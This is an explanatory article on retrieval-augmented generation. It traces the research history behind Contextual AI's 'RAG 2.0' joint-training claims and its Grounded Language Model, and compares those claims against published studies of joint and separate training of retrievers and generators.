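# Douwe Kiela's RAG 2.0 and Contextual AI's Grounded Language Model: the claims and the evidence

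## Retrieval-augmented generation before 2024

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches relevant documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. In 2024, the company Contextual AI claimed in *Introducing RAG 2.0* that training the search component and the language model together beats systems assembled from ready-made parts by a large margin. In 2025, it released a Grounded Language Model, built to answer from supplied documents. VentureBeat reported the company's claim that the model had the highest factual accuracy in the industry.

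Douwe Kiela and Amanpreet Singh founded Contextual AI in 2023. They had first worked together at Facebook in 2016, and both moved in early 2022 to Hugging Face, which distributes open AI models. Kiela had also co-written the paper that gave RAG its name, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), with Lewis, Perez and nine others. In June 2023, the company announced its plan to build language models for businesses in *Announcing our $20m seed round*. Kiela no longer runs it. In May 2026, Google DeepMind agreed to hire him and more than 20 of the company's researchers and to license its technology. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) reported a price of roughly $100 million, while Babu and Cai's *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* (2026) reported $80–90 million.

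### How a RAG system answers a question

A language model stores what it learned in training in its parameters, the numerical weights of a neural network. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of BERT, a Google model from 2018, which correctly fills the gap in "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom". That fact is spread across BERT's weights, so there is no single entry for the pound that someone could look up or correct. The size of the network also limits how many such facts it can store.

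A model's weights also stop changing when training ends, so they contain nothing about later events. Contextual AI complained in 2023 that ChatGPT had no information about events after September 2021 and that BERT still identified Obama as president. Relying on the weights for facts leads to invented answers too, which researchers call hallucinations. A model writes by picking likely next words, and some word is always the most likely, even when the weights hold almost nothing about the subject. The model can therefore produce a fluent answer with no fact behind it and no source for the reader to check.

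RAG supplies the missing text when someone asks a question. *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2024) uses the example "Which is a flowering plant, Pueraria or Pleiospilos?"

Before any question arrives, the operator cuts a document collection into short passages. A neural network called the document encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and passages on similar topics get similar embeddings. The embeddings are stored in a searchable index. When a question comes in, a second network, the question encoder, turns it into an embedding of the same length. The system then scores passages by the inner product of the question and passage embeddings, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and keeps the few passages with the highest scores. The two encoders and the index together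 make up the retriever.

For the botanical question, the retriever returns one passage describing Pleiospilos as a genus of succulent flowering plants and another describing Pueraria as a genus of plants native to Asia. The system then writes a prompt with an instruction to read the documents first, the two passages, and the question, in that order. The language model, called the generator in this role, answers "Pleiospilos".

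That answer is grounded, meaning that it agrees with the supplied documents, but those documents can be incomplete or wrong. Here, the second passage omits that Pueraria, the genus of the kudzu vine, also flowers, so the answer is poor botany.

### The 2020 paper

Lewis and colleagues put their system together from two existing networks. For the retriever they took Dense Passage Retriever, a pair of encoders based on BERT, and for the generator BART-large, a model with about 400 million parameters. Their document collection was Wikipedia as of December 2018, cut into 21 million passages. One formula joins the two parts:

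p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

Here x is the question, y an answer and z a retrieved passage. The left side, p(y|x), is the probability that the whole system gives answer y to question x. On the right, p(z|x) is the probability that the retriever assigns to passage z for this question, which it computes by exponentiating the inner-product scores and scaling them to add up to 1. The other term, p(y|x,z), is the probability that the generator writes y given both the question and passage z. The sign Σ means multiplying these two probabilities for each retrieved passage and adding up the results. Training used five or ten passages per question. An answer therefore gets a high probability when high-ranked passages make it likely.

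The paper has two versions of the system. RAG-Sequence applies the formula to the whole answer. RAG-Token applies it separately to each token (a word or piece of a word), so one answer can draw on several passages.

On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, RAG-Sequence reached 44.5% exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer after minor clean-up. T5, an 11-billion-parameter model without retrieval, reached 34.5%. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, RAG still answered 11.8% of questions correctly, partly by piecing together clues and partly from parametric knowledge (what BART had learned in training). Exact match counts these answers as correct, though a strict test of groundedness might not.

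Lewis and colleagues also tested whether changing the documents changes the answers. They asked the system who held each of 82 political offices, such as the presidency of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 holders when its index contained the 2016 Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 holders when it contained the 2018 version. When index and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% or less. They did not retrain the system between runs, so the test supports the idea that an operator can update a RAG system by replacing its documents.

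### How a good answer trains the retriever

Lewis and colleagues trained the 2020 system's pretrained networks further on pairs of questions and correct answers, adjusting them to maximize p(y|x), the probability of the correct answer. The training data did not specify which passage to retrieve. Because p(y|x) depends on both the retriever's probabilities and the generator's, training updated both the question encoder and BART.

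Lewis and colleagues kept the document encoder fixed during training. Any change to it would have made the stored embeddings out of date, and the system would have had to recompute all 21 million of them periodically. They got strong results without doing this.

A small example shows how the quality of an answer can train a search component. Suppose the retriever returns two passages and gives each a probability of 0.5. With the first in view, the generator gives the right answer a probability of 0.8; with the second, 0.2. The formula then yields

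p(y|x) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

The first passage contributed 0.4 of this total, or 80%, and the second 0.1, or 20%. These shares are the passages' posterior probabilities, meaning their probabilities given the right answer. The priors are the probabilities of 0.5 that the retriever started with. The training signal for each passage's score is its posterior minus its prior, which is +0.3 for the first passage and −0.3 for the second. A training step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, would raise the first score by 0.3 and lower the second by 0.3, moving the first passage's retrieval probability from 0.5 to about 0.65. Real steps are much smaller. Because the passage embeddings were fixed, the 2020 system could change the scores only by moving the question's embedding, towards the first passage and away from the second.

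Guu and colleagues had written the same rule in general form a few months earlier:

r(z) = [p(y|x,z) / p(y|x) − 1] p(z|x)

The signal r(z) is positive exactly when passage z makes the right answer more likely than the retrieved passages do on average. If the generator does equally well with every passage, the signal is zero everywhere and the retriever learns nothing. Lewis and colleagues saw this kind of failure in early experiments on story generation. The retriever ended up fetching the same documents regardless of the input, the generator learned to ignore them, and the system did no better than BART alone.

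To measure what training the retriever was worth, they repeated their experiments with the retriever frozen, that is, with no further training for the task. The exact-match scores on the development sets of four question-answering collections were:

| Collection | RAG-Sequence, frozen retriever | RAG-Sequence, trained retriever | RAG-Token, frozen retriever | RAG-Token, trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
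| Natural Questions | 41.2 | 44.0 | 37.8 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA | 52.1 | 55.8 | 50.1 | 54.8 |
| WebQuestions | 41.8 | 44.9 | 37.1 | 46.5 |
| CuratedTrec | 52.6 | 53.4 | 51.1 | 51.9 |

Training the retriever helped in every row, by 0.8 to 9.4 points. The CuratedTrec gains are too small to mean much, since 0.8 points is about one of the 134 questions in that development set. The gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA are more impressive than they look, because even the frozen retriever, Dense Passage Retriever, had already been trained on questions from those two collections.

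The generator was trained in both conditions, however, so the table measures the loss from freezing only the retriever and has no figures for a system in which both parts are frozen. On one fact-checking task, the trained retriever scored 74.5%, below the 75.1% scored by BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query.

### REALM and Atlas

REALM, which a Google team published in February 2020, took joint training further than the RAG paper did. Guu and colleagues hid words in sentences and trained a retriever and a BERT-style model together to fill them in. In one test, the missing word was "Fermat", in a sentence stating that an equilateral triangle can be drawn with a straightedge and compass because 3 is a Fermat prime. BERT alone gave the missing word a probability of about one in a hundred trillion. REALM, averaging over eight retrieved candidates,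 gave it 0.129 because of passages such as one on the Fermat prime 257.

During pre-training, REALM also trained the document encoder, which required a separate job to re-embed some 13 million passages and rebuild the index about every 500 training steps. When Guu and colleagues rebuilt the index 30 times less often, exact match on Natural Questions fell from 38.2 to 28.7, so a system that trains its document encoder cannot easily cut back on re-indexing. REALM kept the document encoder fixed during the final training on questions and answers.

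In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) applied joint training to larger models, with up to 11 billion parameters. They estimated that re-indexing 37 million passages every 1,000 steps added about 30% to the computation. They also compared ways of adapting the finished system to three tasks. With 64 training examples per task, the average score was 41.1 with a fixed retriever, 45.7 with only the question encoder trained, as in the 2020 RAG paper, and 44.1 with everything trained. With 1,024 examples, full training scored highest at 51.7, compared with 51.0 for training the question encoder and 48.3 for a fixed retriever.

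The Atlas results show less benefit from joint training at the earlier, general training stage, before the system sees any particular task. Models that went through this stage with a fixed retriever averaged 51.1 after 1,024 task examples. Those with a jointly trained retriever averaged between 49.6 and 51.4, depending on the training method. Models that skipped the stage scored 34.9. Izacard and colleagues concluded that the stage mostly benefits the language model, which learns to use and combine what the retriever returns.

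REALM's results had suggested the opposite. Replacing only the baseline's retriever with the trained one raised the score from 31.3 to 37.4, while replacing only its reading model raised it to 35.3. The systems' different starting retrievers may explain the discrepancy. REALM's baseline retriever put the answer among its top five passages for only 13.9% of questions, which left much room for improvement, while Atlas began with a newer general-purpose retriever. Either way, readers cannot judge a claim that joint training helps without knowing which part was frozen in the comparison system.

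### Frozen parts become the norm

Most people who built RAG systems after 2022 did none of this training. The plain sequence of indexing, retrieval and generation became prominent shortly after ChatGPT came into wide use, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2023). *Information Retrieval Meets Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the most common approach was to treat the language model as a black box and put outside evidence into its prompt. By then, OpenAI had released a Retrieval Plugin for searching personal and company documents.

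One reason was that the joint training in REALM and Atlas adjusts the language model's weights, while companies such as OpenAI offered their largest models only through an interface that takes in text and returns a response. *REPLUG* (2023) calls the older approach infeasible for such models. As a compromise, it leaves the language model frozen and trains the retriever to suit it. This is possible because, as the worked example above shows, the signal to the retriever depends on the probability that the language model gives to the right answer, and computing that probability does not require changing the model's weights.

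*A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a language model performs better when retrieved text is added to its input, even if neither the model nor the retriever is trained further. A developer could therefore set up such a system without any training data.

The argument against combining a separately trained retriever and language model was that neither had been trained to work with the other. A language model trained without retrieval is easily distracted by irrelevant text in its prompt, as *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) points out, and a retriever trained separately has no information about which passages the language model can use. The same paper acknowledges that re-embedding millions or billions of documents at every training step is impractical, so joint training has to use an index that is partly out of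 date.

Contextual AI favored joint training from the start. In its launch post of June 2023, the company dismissed the RAG systems of the time as the work of developers who "cobble together a VectorDB and an LLM" (a vector database and a large language model), and said that the future lay in modules that were "closely integrated and jointly optimized". When the company named that idea RAG 2.0 nine months later, it used plain "RAG" for systems made of frozen, off-the-shelf models. That fairly described common practice in 2023, but not the system that Kiela and his co-authors had built in 2020.

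## RAG 2.0 in 2024: training retriever and generator together

Contextual AI's *Our Research* dates the announcement of RAG 2.0 to March 19, 2024. In the announcement, the company called a typical RAG system a "Frankenstein's monster" made from a ready-made embedding model, a vector database and a language model that developers can steer only through its prompt. Each part works, but the company argued that the whole is brittle, is not trained for the customer's field, and lets errors cascade from one part to the next. It said such systems rarely become good enough for production.

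Contextual AI's remedy was to pretrain, fine-tune and align all the parts as a single system. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on general text. Fine-tuning adapts a model to a task, and alignment adjusts its answers to what users want. The company said it backpropagated through both the language model and the retriever. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, so that training can adjust the weights to reduce it. Errors in the answer could therefore train the retriever too, as in the 2020 paper.

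Contextual AI pointed to the history of deep learning, in which systems trained end to end have repeatedly beaten hand-tuned ones. It also argued that a system meant for RAG should be trained for RAG. The second argument is a good reason not to leave the parts frozen, but it supports training them separately just as well as training them together.

### What was new and what the company left out

Lewis, Kiela and their co-authors had trained their retriever and generator together only on the final task, while REALM and Atlas also used joint training during pretraining. According to Contextual AI, RAG 2.0 added larger, commercial models and alignment of the whole system.

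The company also said that customers were using its newest fine-tuning and alignment techniques, including GRIT and KTO. GRIT trains one language model to both produce embeddings and write text, with an instruction in the input selecting the task. KTO aligns a model using individual answers that people have marked as good or bad, whereas more common methods need people to compare pairs of answers. Both would suit RAG 2.0, since GRIT could merge the retriever and generator into one network and KTO could train the system on simple ratings from a customer's staff. Contextual AI did not explain whether or how it used either technique to train its Contextual Language Models (CLMs), the systems it built with RAG 2.0.

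It also left out the size of the CLMs, the training data, the formula that linked answers to retrieval, and whether training changed the document encoder. The last omission matters because changing the encoder means re-indexing the documents, which was a computational burden in REALM and Atlas.

A few more details came out in August 2024, when the company raised $80 million. NVIDIA's *From RAG to Richness* describes a system that combined several retrievers for different kinds of data with a reranker, a network that improves the order of the retrieved passages. The system could use open language models such as Mistral and Llama. Other companies had already pretrained those models, so "pretrains" in the announcement presumably meant further training of an existing model, at least for customers who chose one of them.

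Kiela told NVIDIA that RAG 2.0 was roughly ten times better than competing products in "parameter accuracy and performance". For example, he said, a model with 70 billion parameters could run on hardware built for 7 billion without losing accuracy. NVIDIA, whose venture arm had just invested in Contextual AI, published the claim without measurements.

### The published tests

Contextual AI claimed that the CLMs beat strong RAG systems built on GPT-4 and on the best open models, such as Mixtral, "by a large margin". It published the results as charts, with no scores in the text. No reliable source appears to state the scores either, so the size of the margin is unknown.

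Contextual AI tested question answering on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, all scored by exact match. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, but the company let each system search only once per question. For faithfulness, it used HaluEvalQA, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from invented ones, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. It used FreshQA to test knowledge of recent events, with a web search index as the document collection.

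Contextual AI used FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial filings, as a stand-in for customers' confidential data. It reported that the CLMs also outperformed the other systems on this test, and that it had seen similar gains in law and hardware engineering.

Contextual AI used two kinds of frozen baseline. "Vanilla RAG" received only the question and the retrieved text. The stronger baseline, called "RAG", also had a few worked examples in its prompt, carefully cut passages and hand-tuned instructions. Contextual AI said it had put significant effort into these baselines, and this makes the comparison fairer. Worked examples, for instance, show a model how short an answer should be, which matters a great deal under exact-match scoring.

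Even so, neither baseline was trained for the task. A CLM could have won because its generator had learned to answer questions from documents, because its retriever had learned to find better documents, or because the two had learned together. The announcement doesn't compare the CLM with a system whose retriever and generator were trained separately, from the same starting models and on the same data, so it can't show how much joint training contributed.

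Contextual AI reported no GPT-4 results on either faithfulness test. The company said it could not evaluate GPT-4 on them directly because they require logits, a model's raw scores for each possible next token. Its claim to have beaten GPT-4 therefore does not cover faithfulness, which would be central to its case for its 2025 model. TruthfulQA is also an odd measure of groundedness, because it rewards true answers whether or not they come from the documents.

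The company's last test measured how well systems find facts in a long text. Contextual AI compiled 2 million tokens of biographies and asked more than 100 questions about the people in them, using excerpts from 2,000 tokens to the full length. The company tested a CLM and a frozen RAG system at every length, but it tested GPT-4 Turbo, which read the text directly, only up to 32,000 tokens, although that model could take 128,000. Contextual AI reported that RAG 2.0 was more accurate and used much less computing power than long-context models. The saving in computing power comes from retrieval itself, since a frozen system also passes only a few passages to its language model.

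No one outside Contextual AI appears to have published a test of the CLMs. SiliconANGLE's *Contextual AI nabs $80M for its ‘RAG 2.0’ platform* (2024) described the comparison with GPT-4 as an internal test. The closest thing to outside evidence is a multi-year contract with the chip designer Qualcomm, which Contextual AI announced in August 2024. The contract was for a CLM-based tool to search tens of thousands of technical documents. Qualcomm's own prototypes had stalled at low accuracy. Contextual AI said RAG 2.0 "substantially improved" on them but gave no figures, and a Qualcomm vice president praised the "proven results to date". The contract is some evidence that the product worked, but it doesn't show whether joint training, the reranker or more careful engineering made the difference.

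### Joint and separate training compared

*A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison that Contextual AI had not published. The four researchers, from the American bank Capital One, built four RAG systems by pairing each of two embedding models, MiniLM (23 million parameters) and MPNet (109 million), with each of two generators, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Every system retrieved five passages per question from a collection of 29.9 million Wikipedia passages.

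To train the two parts separately, Lawton and colleagues first trained the embedding model to bring the embeddings of questions closer to those of documents that people had labelled as relevant. They trained the generator to write the correct answer from whatever the original embedding model retrieved. They then combined the two trained parts.

For joint training, they used the two formulas from the 2020 paper, RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token. They also tried training in two phases, first the generator and then the embedding model, using the correct answers as the signal in both phases.

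The table gives averages over the four systems on two question sets, HotPotQA and PopQA. PopQA contains single-fact questions about both famous and obscure subjects. EM is exact match, and recall measures how well the top five passages cover the labelled documents. The hours are training time on a machine with eight NVIDIA A10 chips.

| Training | HotPotQA EM | HotPotQA recall | Hours | PopQA EM | PopQA recall | Hours |
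|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 19.1 | 0 | 12.6 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Embedding model only | 11.1 | 21.4 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 30.8 | 0.4 |
| Generator only | 28.4 | 19.1 | 23.8 | 32.1 | 17.4 | 2.9 |
| Both, separately | 29.3 | 21.4 | 27.4 | 40.6 | 30.8 | 3.2 |
| Both, in two phases | 30.0 | 25.1 | 61.0 | 41.0 | 33.3 | 9.4 |
| Joint, RAG-Sequence | 29.1 | 24.0 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 32.8 | 7.9 |
| Joint, RAG-Token | 29.5 | 24.3 | 49.3 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 8.0 |

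On HotPotQA, the jointly trained RAG-Token systems beat the untrained ones by 19.2 points. Training the generator alone accounts for 18.1 of those points, adding a separately trained embedding model for 0.9, and joint training for the remaining 0.2. Better retrieval matters more on PopQA, where the total gain is 29.0 points. Training the generator accounts for 19.5 of those, adding the separately trained embedding model for 8.5, and joint training for 1.0.

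Even these small differences are inconsistent. On HotPotQA, joint training with RAG-Token raised exact match by 1.1 and 1.2 points in the two systems with MPNet, but lowered it by 0.5 and 1.1 points in the two with MiniLM. On PopQA, both MiniLM systems improved, while MPNet with Llama 3 lost 0.6 points. Lawton and colleagues concluded that all methods that train both the retriever and the generator are about equally effective.

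A jointly trained system can therefore score far higher than a frozen one even when joint training contributes almost nothing. The gap in Contextual AI's charts was probably smaller than the 19 to 29 points here, because its stronger baselines had worked examples to learn from. Lawton and colleagues gave their untrained generators only an instruction to use as few words as possible, so some of what the generators learned in training was probably the expected form of an answer. Before training, the average on HotPotQA was 10.3 for exact match but 19.8 for F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

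The recall figures are another reason to doubt that exact match is evidence of groundedness. When only the generator was trained, the systems answered 32.1% of PopQA questions correctly, but recall was just 17.4%. Many of the correct answers must have come from passages without a label or from the generator's parametric knowledge.

Joint training does have the practical advantage of working without labelled documents. A business may have thousands of past questions and answers but no record of which page supports each answer, and labelling the pages takes a lot of work. The joint methods also retrieved more of the labelled documents than the separately trained embedding models did, although they had never seen the labels. Lawton and colleagues caution that separate training might do as well if it processed more than eight examples at a time. The two-phase method needs no labels either, and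 it did about as well as joint training on both question sets. The benefit seems to come from letting the retriever learn from answers, whether or not the generator is trained at the same time.

Where labels exist, separate training is much faster. Joint training with RAG-Token took 1.8 times as long on HotPotQA and 2.5 times as long on PopQA.

The study may understate what joint training can do. Each model made only one pass through the training data, and none of the systems had a reranker or searched more than once per question. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and Lawton and colleagues tried nine rates for the retriever and nine for the generator. Testing every combination for joint training would have taken 81 runs per system, so they reused the best rates from the two-phase method. They also kept the document embeddings fixed. They studied only fine-tuning, whereas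 Contextual AI claimed to pretrain and align its systems jointly as well. Atlas had found little benefit from joint pretraining, but no comparable test of joint alignment seems to exist.

### Studies that report larger gains

Separate training is still the norm, according to *The Virtuous Cycle* (2026). Several recent studies have tried joint training, mostly in systems that differ from those Lawton and colleagues tested.

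The closest comparison is in *CoSearch* (Zeng, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which studies agentic search. In agentic search, a language model, called the agent, reasons about a question, sends a query, reads the results and repeats these steps until it can answer. A fixed retriever supplied 50 passages for each query, and a ranker, a language model with 7 billion parameters, picked five. In one version, Zeng and colleagues trained the ranker beforehand on a separate collection of relevance judgments, then froze it while they trained the agent. In the other, they trained the ranker and agent together by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives a reward for good results.

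Joint training raised the average F1 over seven question sets from 0.553 to 0.568 with a 7-billion-parameter agent, and from 0.460 to 0.471 with a 3-billion-parameter one. An artificial ranker that always put passages containing the correct answer first reached 0.626 with the larger agent and 0.558 with the smaller, so much larger gains were possible.

A further experiment suggests that the difference does not come simply from training the joint ranker on these question sets, which the frozen ranker had not trained on. The joint ranker was rewarded both for picking passages that contained the answer and for helping the agent to answer correctly. When Zeng and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers, F1 fell from 0.619 to 0.612 on questions that need one fact and from 0.529 to 0.508 on those that need several. Weighted by the number of question sets, the average is about 0.553, the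 same as the frozen ranker's score. Their own average is 0.560 because it gives the two groups equal weight. This is decent evidence for Contextual AI's view that a search component should learn from final answers, though the benefit is only about 1.5 points.

*Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a bigger improvement from training an agent and its retriever in turns. After two rounds, the pair averaged 45.0% exact match on the same seven question sets, compared with 41.7% for the same agent with E5, a ready-made retriever. A third round brought no further improvement. E5 had no training for the task, however, so this is again a comparison with a frozen retriever. The new retriever also raised the scores of two agents from other research groups by 2.0 and 2.3 points, although it had never trained with them. Much of the gain therefore came from the retriever being better at this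 kind of search, and less from a close fit with one particular agent.

The most striking retrieval result is from *CLaRa*, by He, Bai and colleagues (2025) at Apple and the University of Edinburgh. They compressed documents into short lists of numbers used for both search and answering, and trained both steps on the correct answers alone. On HotpotQA, with the right documents guaranteed to be among the candidates, their system's top-five recall was 96.2%, compared with 85.9% for the best reranker trained on labelled documents.

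Its answers were less impressive. Under normal conditions, the best version had an average F1 of 40.3 across four question sets, compared with 36.8 for an untrained RAG system, but its exact match score was lower, at 31.7 against 32.6. He and colleagues also list two earlier systems that trained both the retriever and the generator on ordinary text. One had the highest average F1, 42.0, and the other scored 28.3, below the untrained system. These systems differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the spread shows that the choice of joint training method can matter more than the decision to train jointly.

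Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared such methods, using the same models for each, in *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*. Their own method adds a second retriever during training, which is given the correct answer as well as the question and proposes passages that could have led to that answer. Its exact-match score was 75.2% on TriviaQA and 51.1% on Natural Questions, compared with 72.8% and 50.5% for the 2020 method. They did not test training the retriever and generator separately.

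Cao and colleagues also found that keeping the index fixed can make retrieval less accurate. On a collection of 68,000 passages for answering questions in conversation, they let the document encoder learn and rebuilt the index every 100 training steps. The share of questions for which the 2020 method ranked the right passage first rose from 39.0% to 47.8%, and for their own method it rose from 40.4% to 49.4%. Each rebuild took less than two minutes. For Wikipedia's 24 million passages, a rebuild took six hours, so rebuilding every 100 steps would have added 50 days to a run of 20,000 steps. When they rebuilt that index only every 2,000 to 5,000 steps, they gained very little.

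Full joint training is therefore much more practical for a company's own files than for Wikipedia, which Lawton and colleagues used in their tests. Qualcomm's tens of thousands of documents, even when cut into passages, would probably make a collection small enough to re-index often. Contextual AI has not said whether it did so.

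## The Grounded Language Model, 2025 to 2026

On January 15, 2025, Contextual AI made its platform generally available to businesses. Its press release defined RAG 2.0 as "jointly optimizing the retriever and the generator" (Contextual AI, 2025), but the platform had other parts too. One component extracts text, tables and charts from a customer's files, and another, the "mixture of retrievers", searches them. Kiela told VentureBeat that the mixture of retrievers plans a search strategy for each question before it retrieves anything. A reranker then puts the most relevant passages first, and a language model writes the answer. The system can also search again to improve an answer, whereas the company's 2024 test on HotpotQA allowed only one search per question.

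In *Announcing the General Availability of the Contextual AI Platform*, Kiela explained that customers could tune the system by supplying sample questions, ideal answers and the evidence supporting each answer. The platform uses these to tune retrieval and generation together. Lawton and colleagues showed that joint training can work without this evidence. Customers who have it could train retrieval and generation separately in less time.

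Kiela also reported "over 15 percent greater accuracy" than competing RAG systems in several customers' work. He did not name the competitors or give the underlying scores, so the figure could mean a rise from 60% to 75% or from 60% to 69%. Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, said in SiliconANGLE's *Contextual AI launches RAG 2.0 platform* (2025) that businesses were still nervous about giving important tasks to such systems because they had little confidence in the systems' accuracy.

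### The problem of ignored documents

Contextual AI released its Grounded Language Model (GLM) on March 4, 2025, made it the default generator for new systems on its platform, and also sold access to it separately. The company's *Introducing the most grounded language model in the world* explains why it built the model. Many efforts to prevent hallucinations concentrate on finding the right documents, but the company had found that general-purpose models often give wrong answers even with the right documents in their prompts. They rely on what they learned in training, fail to follow instructions to keep to the sources, or lose track in long conversations. A debugging assistant, for example, might use general chip schematics and overlook the ones in the customer's own manuals. The company published no figures on how often this happens.

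Contextual AI defined groundedness as the degree to which the retrieved information supports an answer and the answer accurately reflects that information. Under this definition, a grounded model uses only relevant information from the documents and refuses to answer if the documents are irrelevant. A model that refuses too readily makes few unsupported claims but is not very useful. The company did not report how often the GLM refuses, or how often it does so wrongly.

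Kiela gave VentureBeat an example of what accurate reflection requires, in which a document says that a formula is true only for most cases. Most language models, he said, repeat the formula as if it always held, while the GLM responds, "Actually, it only says that this is true for most cases." The other models' mistake is easy to miss because a reader who checks the source will find the formula there. Kiela gave no test results with the example.

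### How the GLM works

The fullest public account of the GLM's training is an undated case study by Google Cloud, which supplied the computing power. The case study is marketing material, but it quotes two Contextual AI researchers. The company had thought it might need to build a model from scratch, but it started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and concentrated on mid-training and post-training. Mid-training usually means further training on a large body of selected text, and post-training covers the fine-tuning and alignment that follow.

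The GLM's training included reinforcement learning. Contextual AI had already built two Llama-based reward models, which score answers. LMUnit scores how well an answer meets a stated criterion, and the Groundedness Reward Model checks answers for possible hallucinations. William Berrios, a researcher at Contextual AI, said the company drew on this work for the GLM's reinforcement learning, but he did not specify which reward model scored the GLM's answers. A reward model's scores can train a language model to keep to its documents without anyone writing a correct answer to every question, but they can also train it to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

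The accounts differ on the starting model. In January 2025, Kiela wrote that the company had built the platform's grounded models with Llama 3.3, while the March announcement mentions only "Meta Llama 3". The two accounts may describe different versions of the GLM, since Contextual AI's *Generate*, a reference page for developers, lists two.

None of these accounts mentions training the GLM together with a retriever. When the GLM is sold separately, a developer sends it a question and a list of passages, and it returns an answer without doing any searching itself. The whole request can be up to 32,000 tokens long, a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's limit in 2024.

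The GLM adds citations to its answers during generation, so a reader can trace each piece of information to a passage. The model generates these citations itself, so they can be wrong. Less than three weeks after the release, Contextual AI (2025) added a separate check to its platform. A specialized model scores how well the documents support each part of an answer, and the interface then marks unsupported claims. The company called this "an extra layer of defense", which implies that the GLM still makes unsupported claims.

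Developers can also turn on the avoid_commentary setting, which tells the GLM to leave out conversational remarks that are not tied to the sources. If an employee asks about annual leave, "You have 25 days" would come from the staff handbook, while "It's good to plan ahead" would be commentary. The setting is off by default because such remarks can make an answer more helpful. According to the reference page, commentary contains no verifiable claims, but such remarks can be hard to identify. "Most people find that enough" sounds like small talk, but it is a factual claim that the handbook may not support.

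### Grounded answers can be false

Suppose a shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14 last month but left the old policy in its document collection. A customer asks how long she has to return a coat, and the retriever finds only the old policy. A perfectly grounded model correctly cites that document and answers "30 days", which is fully supported but false. A model that had learned of the new rule in training and answered "14 days" would be right but ungrounded.

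A model that refuses to answer from irrelevant documents still has this problem, because the old policy is relevant to the question. Training a model to defer to its documents makes it less likely to correct their errors. That may still be a good tradeoff for a business, since outdated documents are easy to replace.

The other remedy is better retrieval. A week after the GLM, Contextual AI released a reranker that follows plain-language instructions, such as to favor recent documents. The reranker has no access to today's date, so the company advised users to name the period they want. Later that month, the company added a date filter for documents to its platform. Either tool could keep the old returns policy from reaching the GLM, if the new policy is in the collection and the dates are right.

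VentureBeat's phrase "highest factual accuracy in the industry" therefore goes further than the company's own announcement, which called the GLM the most grounded model.

### Tests on customer data

As evidence for that title, Contextual AI offered a score of 88% on FACTS Grounding, Google's public benchmark, and a comparison with leading general-purpose models on four private datasets, each from a different customer industry. The company's own data team built the datasets to target common failures in complicated, noisy business documents. Contextual AI ranked the models by Elo score, a rating system from chess, and reported that the GLM did better than the others.

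An Elo score summarizes the results of many head-to-head matches. In the usual version, the expected result for model A against model B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings, and E is A's expected share of the points, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Equal ratings give an expected share of 50%, a rating lead of 100 gives 64%, and a rating lead of 400 gives 91%. After each match, a model's rating goes up if it did better than expected and down if it did worse.

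Contextual AI chose this method to give more weight to difficult questions. If five models answer a question and only one is right, that model wins four matches, whereas if all five are right, none gains an advantage. This is a sensible way to separate strong models, but the ratings don't show how often each one is wrong. Suppose one model answers 95% of questions correctly and another 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. With draws counted as half, the first model earns 52.5% of the points, a lead of about 17 Elo points. Two models that are right 55% and 50% of the time would be the same distance apart, though both would probably be too unreliable for customers.

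Discarding draws would also increase the 95% model's lead over the 90% model from 17 points to about 130 on the same answers. Contextual AI did not explain how it handled draws.

The choice of questions may also have favored the GLM. A dataset built around the failures of general-purpose models gives those models a lower score than a random sample of customers' questions would. Contextual AI did not say whose failures its team had collected, or whether the GLM had trained on similar material. The result is therefore a poor guide to performance on everyday questions, although focusing on hard cases is reasonable for a company trying to improve its product.

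Outsiders cannot check the result because they don't have the questions, the documents or the models' answers. The written announcement also omits the number of questions and who or what judged the answers. Customers' confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the documents, but the company could still have published its scoring method. Outsiders could test the GLM on their own documents, since the company gave new users enough free credit for a million input tokens and a million output tokens.

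### Selling the parts separately

A developer who buys access to the GLM alone has to connect it to a retriever that was not trained with it. Contextual AI called this kind of assembled system a "Frankenstein's monster" in 2024 and repeated the phrase to VentureBeat when it launched the GLM. It then started selling its reranker separately in March 2025 and its document parser in May.

The company answered that the GLM would probably improve a customer's existing system, and that the full platform would do better still because Contextual AI had optimized its parts together. Both claims can be true, since a better generator can help any RAG system even if joint training would help more. In Lawton and colleagues' experiments, training the generator alone brought most of the improvement, which makes a separate GLM a sensible product. The company does not appear to have compared the full platform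 with a GLM attached to a good, separately trained retriever.

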